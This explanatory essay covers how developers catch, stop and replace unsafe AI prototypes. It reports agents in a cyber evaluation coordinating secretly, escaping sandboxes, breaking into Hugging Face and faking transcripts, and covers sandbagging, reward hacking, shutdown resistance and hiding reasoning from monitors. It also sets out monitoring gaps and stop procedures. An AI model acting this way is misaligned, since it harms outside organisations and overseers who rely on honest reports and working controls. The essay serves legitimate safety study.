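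OpenAI has found the opposite effect. In November 2026 its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models treated warnings in a safety test and in similar real work taken from anonymised Codex logs. The models said they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about obeying warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the second case, they presumably treated the genuine warning as a trick. Infobae notes that the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

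These results mean that a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score a little, because the error can go in either direction and its size varies with the model and the test. Comparing test behaviour with real behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a good remedy, but it is possible only once people are using the model for real work. More realistic tests also help, although OpenAI warns that an environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next.

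Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also claims, based on the company's alignment assessment, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5.2's abilities weaken this claim but maintains that it had more than enough other support for its conclusion. That support includes monitoring during training and reviews of how staff use the model, so the company now relies more on observation and less on tests alone.

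### Failing a test on purpose

A model that recognises a capability evaluation could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous prototype might then stay below a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards that a high score would trigger. In one of OpenAI and Apollo's scenarios, o3 faced a chemistry test after finding a document saying that the developer would not deploy models scoring above 50%. It reasoned that it should get some answers wrong, and did. Because the scenario gave the model a motive, the result shows that a model can sandbag but provides little evidence of how often models do.

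In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested how well investigators can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and taught some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that read a model's internal activity looked more promising at first but also proved unreliable.

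Brief extra training worked best. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability, although the same training could also improve an honest model and so raise a false alarm. This is fairly encouraging for developers, who have the weights and can train a copy on any task whose answers they know. The method is less useful for problems nobody has solved, and it would be hard to apply to a model that does slightly poor work across thousands of research tasks, where no single result looks suspicious.

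Scores can also be too high. In the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, agents quickly worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They believed the scoring software would check their method, but OpenAI's version did not. Without reading the transcripts, OpenAI could have credited the model with a skill it had not shown.

### Searching for a planted flaw

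A developer can investigate a model freely, as an auditor examines a company, instead of running a fixed set of tests. Researchers test whether this works by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to look for it.

Anthropic published the best-known experiment in March 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in RL. They gave a language model invented documents about biases in these scorers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. In effect, it had acquired a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed would score highly.

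Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. Three of them could examine its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective, using interpretability tools, probing conversations and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that access to the weights and data helps. This favours the developer's own staff, who can have the same access and, if the company allows it, the same time.

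Human teams are too slow to audit every checkpoint, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent. The agent uncovered the objective in 13% of single investigations, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench*, a 2026 successor by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the investigator very little because it used them poorly. The most effective tools got other models to write varied prompts for the suspect model. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.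 Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and additional training to resist confessing made models even harder to catch.

If detection depends as much on how a flaw got in as that last result suggests, success in these experiments with planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. A planted flaw usually comes from a short, separate piece of training, which can leave a recognisable trace in the data or the weights. An accidental flaw may develop over millions of ordinary tasks, with no single document that reveals it. Auditors in an experiment also have good reason to think there is a flaw to find. Real auditors don't, so when they find nothing, they have to decide whether the model is sound or they haven't looked hard enough.

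Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones, since researchers train some of these models to hide them. OpenAI's auditing agents did find natural flaws, which is better evidence that auditing is worthwhile than finding planted ones. But researchers can count the flaws an audit missed only in experiments where they planted the flaws themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident tested OpenAI's ability to detect a dangerous prototype. The main model involved was for internal research only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the company's shorter account describe the sequence of events.

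| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages | No known response |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cyber evaluation took control of the package service | A security tool raised an alert; responders linked the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
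| 4–7 July | Heavy activity put the service out of action | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 16–17 July | Activity on OpenAI's own network continued | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
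| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and link its agents to the breach |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that brought a full response. The attack on Hugging Face began eight days before that alert, and Hugging Face found the intrusion first.

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt's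 (2026) summary of the investigation attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest to the internal one.

The evaluation provoked much of this behaviour. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also influenced one another, so their failures were far from independent. One agent hesitated over attacking an outside company, then went ahead after another posted "GO". A few others refused to take part after reading the board.

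OpenAI already had software that could read the models' reasoning and flag misconduct, but did not run it on this evaluation. The company had used it mainly to monitor staff use of coding agents and many of its large training runs. OpenAI had also removed its products' usual safeguards to measure the models' full cyber ability. That was a good reason to switch off a filter that would block hacking, but it does not explain the lack of monitoring, since a program that only reads the transcripts would not have lowered the score.

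OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, as the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring works. The outside investigators cannot confirm the estimate, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

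Somebody would also have had to act on an earlier alert for it to help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The responders in June knew about the message board and let the evaluation continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents were cooperating, although an internal team had seen signs of it in May. Different people held different pieces of the evidence, a problem that better software would not have solved. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for passing on concerns.

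Warning signs also appeared during training. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as the run went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, had also risen sharply, but the overall rate had stayed roughly level, so monitoring only the total would have missed the increase.

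Future models may try to deceive the developers who monitor them. Agents in the July evaluation looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Greenblatt describes these entries as small, easily noticed trials, and saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. The agents were trying to fool the scoring software and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A model trying to hide its actions from its developers could use the same techniques.

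OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This closes the gap that mattered in July. But after the September escape, OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated some cases, which suggests that coverage was not the only weakness.

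### Learning from limited use

Developers reasonably reply that no set of tests can anticipate everything, so they let a small number of staff use a prototype under supervision and learn from what happens. OpenAI caught its long-running model's misbehaviour this way. The company published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cyber evaluations. Supervised use partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test.

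The objection is that the developer then finds the fault only after the model has acted on it. The result was an unwanted post in a programming contest in the case of the long-running model, and a break-in at another company in the Hugging Face case. Victims may not notice what has happened. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its review learned of the activity only when the company told them.

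Software that checks actions before they happen can partly answer this objection. OpenAI has a reviewing model that examines risky steps before an agent takes them, and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Developers can also give a prototype fewer tools and permissions, so that its first serious mistake does less damage. But a model under very tight restrictions does not do quite the same work as the released version, and it may infer from the restrictions that it is being tested.

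Limited use can miss rare failures for the same reason testing can. If staff give a prototype 1,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance they won't see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A million tasks would almost certainly reveal it, but by then it would have happened about 100 times.

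## Does an order to stop take full effect?

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the internet during training and the automatic stop failed. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly and had the technical means to end the run, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. Business Standard reports that staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped at all.

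### What has to stop

Stopping a prototype takes several actions, because training, evaluations and staff use can all happen at once on different copies of the weights. A developer has most control over the training run, since it owns or rents the chips. Engineers can stop the software that adjusts the weights and keep the latest checkpoint. But in reinforcement learning, the model also acts while it trains, and OpenAI runs many of those actions in cloud sandboxes. A program that the model started in a sandbox could keep running after the model has stopped, so engineers have to shut down the sandboxes too.

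An order to stop training does not cover evaluations, which also run on the developer's machines, unless it names them. Stored checkpoints do nothing until somebody loads them, but another team could restart the halted model from one unless the developer knows where every copy is and locks them all away. The developer can easily withdraw access from staff and from partners who use the model over the internet, but a partner with its own copy of the weights would have to cooperate.

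Running agents are harder to deal with because they can leave things behind that other agents can use. By 4 July, agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluation had a permanent account on the company's internal package service and scripts that ran commands there, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI revoked the credentials and took the service offline. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test found security keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create an administrator credential, Axios reports. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also removed what they left behind.

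A developer has the least control over effects outside the company. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could stop the agents, but only Hugging Face could check and repair its own servers. In another case, an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token (a kind of password) in a public repository, according to TechSpot. OpenAI can cancel a token but can't be sure that nobody copied it first.

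Outside organisations can't limit damage they don't know about. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. The Australian authorities say no individual's personal data was involved. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that got round security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expects its review of past activity to take months.

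### The one-hour procedure

OpenAI published a procedure for the most urgent stops on 18 August 2026. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated systems that use more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

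Under the rule, a team that is still unsure after half an hour is meant to pause. This is an improvement on June, when on-call staff let the cyber evaluation continue despite an alert.

The hour begins when the monitoring system surfaces a concern, which may be some time after the model misbehaves. The total time from the act to the stop is

T = s + a + d + e,

where s is the time until the system surfaces the concern, a the time until it issues an alert, d the time people take to decide, and e the time needed to carry out the stop. The August procedure sets a target of 30 minutes for a and a limit of 30 minutes for d. It sets no limit for s, and assumes that e is short.

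The monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference, the computing a model uses to produce its output. If a model needs 10,000 chips to generate its attempts at training tasks, monitoring those attempts takes the equivalent of about 2,000 more. The overhead varies a good deal between workloads, and it gives a company short of chips a reason to monitor less of its work.

It is less clear whether the final step was supposed to be automatic. OpenAI wrote in its August post that the teams "are expected to pause the activity", but CyberScoop, describing the company's technical report eight days later, wrote that unresolved issues would pause the work automatically. By September OpenAI evidently expected an automatic stop in at least some cases. An automatic stop can be faster than a human decision, but staff who count on one may hesitate when it fails.

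OpenAI revised its monitoring in October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated review followed by a human response. Frontier RL runs and staff use of Codex now skip the first layer of detectors and go straight to an AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A single turn can be long, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Those checks would roughly limit s, at least for behaviour the reviewer recognises. Waiting for the next check, issuing the alert and deciding what to do could then take about 90 minutes in total.

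Another change addresses a weakness that the September escape had exposed. When an agent failed to get the information it requested, OpenAI's monitoring sometimes treated this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that, for sensitive work, the system now compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. These records can show that a request left the company even if the agent got no information back.

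By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. At these planned reviews, it can withhold permission without having to find and shut down running agents in a hurry.

### How long known incidents lasted

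The incidents of 2026 mostly lasted far longer than an hour.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time from notice to stop |
|---|---|---|
| August procedure, for comparison | Alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing | 30 minutes, unless staff show that the alert is false |
| Takeover of the package service, June | About a day or less | 7 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | About 8 days after it began, when it was already over | About a day or less, for the agents' remaining activity on OpenAI's own network |
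| Australian health portal, June | 54 days | Unclear |
| Escape during training, 20 September | About 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

The attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face says the attack lasted 4.5 days, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, while OpenAI dates it to 11–13 July. The two companies probably counted from different events. Either way, a procedure that stopped the agents within an hour or two would have prevented most of the attack.

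Diario TI reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if staff had then taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents more than 27 hours before the break-in. But the replay gives little evidence of how staff would have responded to the alert.

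September is a better test of the human response. The monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later, both well within the August targets. Stopping the run then took five times the 30 minutes allowed. Faster detection would have saved a few minutes at most, but a working automatic stop, or a clear rule about what to do when it failed, could have saved more than two hours.

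An hour is still long enough for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to get past the restrictions that kept it off the outside network. Agents can also work in parallel, so 700 of them, roughly the number that joined the July attack, could do 700 hours of work in that time. The procedure is therefore better suited to ending a long intrusion than to preventing a quick leak. To prevent a quick leak, a developer needs barriers that block the action before it happens.

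### Can a model resist being shut down?

None of the reports on the September escape suggests that the model interfered with the automatic stop, but a model with enough access could try. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Researchers have mainly used small simulated settings to study whether a model would use such access to avoid a shutdown.

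Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported the best-known experiment in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems to work through on a computer. Partway through, the researchers told each model that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

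OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were told to finish the list and given no instruction to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added a message telling them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

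Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They suggested that when a model is told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which order takes priority. In their version of the experiment, they ran each condition 1,000 times. When they gave no advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the shutdown in 7% of runs. That rose to 84% when they warned it beforehand and told it to comply, and to 100% when they made clear that shutdown took priority.

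The 7% figure looks worse than it is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around before complying, while Palisade counted only successful resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Gemini often treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. In the version with the advance warning, its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of the runs where it didn't comply immediately.

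They then tried to determine whether the resistance came from confusion about the task or a desire to survive. If a desire to survive had caused Gemini's resistance, a more serious threat should have increased it. They kept the clear instruction but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time. They also moved the shutdown to after the maths task, so that complying would end the model's operation but not stop it from finishing the task. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini then complied in every run, even without the clearer instructions.

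These results are good evidence that unfinished work caused most of the resistance in this setting, and Palisade's researchers largely agree. They are weaker evidence that models have no preference for survival, because a model that treats the situation as a puzzle may not treat the threat to its survival as real. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models could still have a mild preference for survival.

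A later replication supports the finding that clear instructions reduce resistance to shutdown. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, the result of a one-week project in December 2025, reports that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Palisade had found 23.4% for the same model and condition. With DeepMind's clearer wording, o4-mini did not resist in any of 100 runs, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

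However, an experiment by Anthropic is hard to explain as a conflict between two instructions. Models played an assistant at a fictional company that planned to replace them. Most took harmful action to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup. No published test has cleanly separated these causes.

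The practical disagreement is whether instructions can solve the problem. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one of the researchers argued that the worst risks become much more manageable if developers can tell a model that shutdown comes first and it obeys. A critic replied that a model which resists shutdown to finish its work is already reasoning in the dangerous way. Developers can forbid the behaviours they think of, but the same reasoning could lead the model to others. More training on long tasks might also strengthen that reasoning.

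OpenAI's experience in July gives the critic some support. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it had trained the main model involved to be "highly persistent and diligent". Axios reports that in one training run, models sometimes earned rewards after using methods OpenAI had not intended. Such training could make a model more likely to treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about catastrophic cases from the Palisade results, because the experiment used only one kind of task, which was harmless, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are fair objections to predicting a catastrophe from the experiment, but they matter less to a developer trying to stop an agent quickly, for whom even occasional resistance is a problem. The models named here also date from 2025, so newer ones may resist at different rates.

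A developer can end a training run without the model's cooperation by shutting off the machines from outside. The experiments matter most where an agent can change the computer that is supposed to stop it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the stopping mechanism on systems that the model cannot reach. That will be harder if AI models soon do most of OpenAI's security work, as the company expects.

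### What happens to the weights

After everything has stopped, the developer still has the model's files. It can train the model further, store it for study, or delete it. Further training is often the cheapest choice because it saves the cost of pretraining. OpenAI chose it for its long-running model, then restored staff access under monitoring. It chose a new training run instead for the model that escaped in September, and it is unclear whether the company keeps the old weights.

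The argument for keeping the weights is that they are evidence. A developer can learn a lot from records of a model's behaviour alone, as OpenAI's replay of the July incident shows, but researchers need the weights to ask the model new questions, examine its internal activity, or find out whether a new evaluation would have caught the fault. Deleting the weights could also hamper an official inquiry. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reports. It is unclear whether they meant to include weights.

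The case for deletion is that somebody could steal the model and run it without safeguards. An outside attacker or a dishonest employee might do this, or possibly another model. In July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, although Axios does not report that they took any weights. The risk also builds up over time. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, an invented figure, the chance over ten years is

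1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096,

or nearly 10%.

The harm from a theft of the weights probably declines as other developers release comparable models, and the weights' research value may decline too. Developers should probably store the weights of most prototypes offline in encrypted form, let only a few people use them for specified research, and set a date for deciding whether to keep them. Encryption also makes later deletion easier, because destroying every copy of the key makes the files useless. The case for early deletion is strongest when a model's abilities are exceptionally dangerous and the developer doubts its own security.

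Anthropic has ruled out deletion for many of its models. The company promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The promise also covers models that it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on. Anthropic's reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. It also hopes to reduce resistance to shutdown, which models may have less reason to show if their weights will survive. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

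The promise therefore covers some prototypes, presumably including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for weeks. It would not cover a model that Anthropic halted during training or early testing, and the company has not defined how much internal use is "significant". The promise also has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous, so Anthropic might have to protect such a model from theft indefinitely.

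Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Both models had been released to the public, and Anthropic has not described a similar process for a prototype it halts as unsafe.

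## How can a developer tell whether the replacement is safe?

A developer that halts a prototype usually wants to replace it, and tends to test the replacement with evaluations built around the prototype's faults. If the replacement passes, the developer has to work out whether it is safer or only better at passing those tests.

### Patching, retraining and changing the method

The cheapest replacement is a patched version of the same model. Engineers train the halted prototype a little further on examples of the behaviour they want, often using the failures they have just seen. The model was unsafe before the patch, so the patched version is safe only if the extra training changed the underlying tendency, and not just the model's behaviour in situations like the examples.

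A developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, or start from scratch, and train again with the same method. The new model will not have what the old model learned after that checkpoint. But if the method often produces unsafe models, the developer may well produce another.

A more ambitious approach is to change the training method, for example by correcting how the software scores attempts in RL or by removing harmful data. This addresses the cause if the developer has identified it correctly. However, the developer can then infer little from the old method about how often the new one fails, and tests that worked on earlier models may work less well on models trained with the new method.

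Developers often combine these approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes Astra's improved alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in RL.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a share p of a developer's candidate models are unsafe. Its tests catch an unsafe candidate with probability d, the detection rate, and wrongly flag a safe one with probability f, the false-alarm rate. Unsafe candidates that pass make up p(1 − d) of the total, and safe candidates that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a model that passed is unsafe is therefore

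p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose 30% of candidate models are unsafe (p = 0.3), and the test flags 90% of unsafe models (d = 0.9) and 5% of safe ones (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 candidates, 30 of the 300 unsafe models pass, as do 665 of the 700 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is therefore 30 out of 695, or 4.3%. If the detection rate falls to 0.5, that chance rises to 18%, but the developer still sees only a pass. The false-alarm rate has little effect here, since doubling it to 0.1 raises the chance from 4.3% to only 4.5%.

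The detection rate can easily fall from one model to the next, even if the tests stay the same. Engineers may have trained the replacement on material that resembles the tests, or the replacement may be better at recognising when it is being tested. Developers can only roughly estimate d from experiments with planted flaws, and they know even less about p, because they can count only the unsafe models that somebody has caught.

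The formula also applies only if each candidate takes the tests once. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the developer lets every model take the tests up to five times. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe model has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and the chance that a model that passes is unsafe rises from 4.3% to about 15%. A developer that reports only the final, successful test therefore leaves out the number of attempts, which readers need to judge the risk.

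### Learning from a rejection

When a candidate fails, the developer learns about the method that produced it as well as the model itself. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether its method produces unsafe models 10% or 80% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The tests have the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, 0.9 and 0.05. If the first candidate passes, it has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe.

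Suppose the first candidate fails. The tests would reject 13.5% of candidates from the better method and 73% from the worse one, so the rejection raises the chance that the developer has the worse method from 50% to 84%. If the developer trains a second candidate in the same way and it passes, the chance that it is unsafe is 19%. If the second is also rejected and a third passes, the chance that the third is unsafe is 27%.

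The second candidate deserves less trust than a first candidate with the same result. A developer that treats each replacement as a fresh start will underestimate the danger, and will underestimate it more with every failure. The developer can bring the danger back down by improving the tests or by changing the method in a way that addresses the cause of the failure.

How much a rejection should worry the developer depends on its explanation. If engineers find that they loaded the wrong data file, they have learned little about the method, because the next run will use the right file. An unexplained failure is more worrying, but a developer under pressure may accept the first plausible accident as the whole explanation.

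### Selecting with a detector and training against it

A developer with a test for misalignment can run it after training and discard models that fail, or use it during training and penalise the model for failing. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that the first approach is useful and the second is bound to fail.

MacDermott's example supposes that 90% of the models a developer trains will be misaligned. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights is enough to make a failing model pass while it remains misaligned. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because training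 will find the tiny change and hide the misalignment from the test.

The 50% follows from the arithmetic, but the 10% is a judgement about how training behaves, as MacDermott says. Selection is also expensive. With his numbers, only 18% of candidates pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. That may be affordable if each attempt repeats only some post-training, but probably not if it repeats pretraining. Selection also achieves little if the training method or the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

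A reader replied that the example treats training ideas as independent, but that they probably succeed or fail together, because either alignment is fairly easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. The calculation above describes this kind of dependence, where one rejection made the next pass less reassuring. MacDermott agreed that selection matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but thought testing would still help if alignment is easy, because some ideas would probably still fail.

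Other critics think he draws the line between training and selection too sharply. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to his post, argues that ordinary training already includes many signals related to alignment. On this view, it is better to train on some of these signals and hold back others, and the ones held back determine how well the developer can measure the result.

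Training against a test can also make a model truly better. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* considers that such training might favour aligned models over schemers, which deliberately hide their aims. It points out that this is not enough, because training still selects for any model that passes, including a schemer good enough to fool the monitor.

In MacDermott's example, 81 out of 100 models are misaligned and fail the test. Training against the test would match selection only if it fixed about half of those 81 and hid the problem in the rest. In the earlier example, where only 30% of candidates are unsafe, it would have to fix 95% of the failures. So a developer with a good method and a good test has the most to lose by training against the test.

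*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how the problem arises in practice. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making a program end before the tests could fail it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Mild pressure helped somewhat, but under stronger pressure the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions, so the monitor missed much of the cheating it would previously have caught.

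Baker and colleagues concluded that developers should avoid strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. OpenAI's system card for Astra suggests that avoiding it may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning as RL went on. It also includes less incriminating information there than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

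A compromise is to use a detector in training without letting it set the score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity while it answers. An expensive, reliable labeller judges the suspicious answers, a cheap, fallible one judges the rest, and the model learns from their judgements. The cheap labeller may still mistakenly approve a dishonest answer that fools the detector, so the model keeps some incentive to deceive, but a weaker one than a direct penalty for being caught would create.

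### Automated repair

Developers are starting to use AI agents to repair models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work from Anthropic and its fellows programme in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery of users and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores on several benchmarks and tried again.

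To check that better test scores meant better models, the researchers hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, then ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. They used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit, but did not use Petri to choose anything. The top-scoring method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the chosen methods improved the audit results in almost every case. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A developer that patches a prototype against a test built from a single incident risks the same result.

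Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to repairing a real prototype. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on the audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiment. The researchers did reject repairs that made the model more aware of being tested.

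They did not test whether repairs last through extensive RL on other tasks. This matters because a developer may want to repair a model partway through training and then continue making it more capable. The developer should at least repeat the safety tests after the last stage of training.

When repairs are cheap, it is also easier to keep trying until something passes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. The researchers acknowledge that even without cheating, the best of about 150 noisy results will tend to look better than it is.

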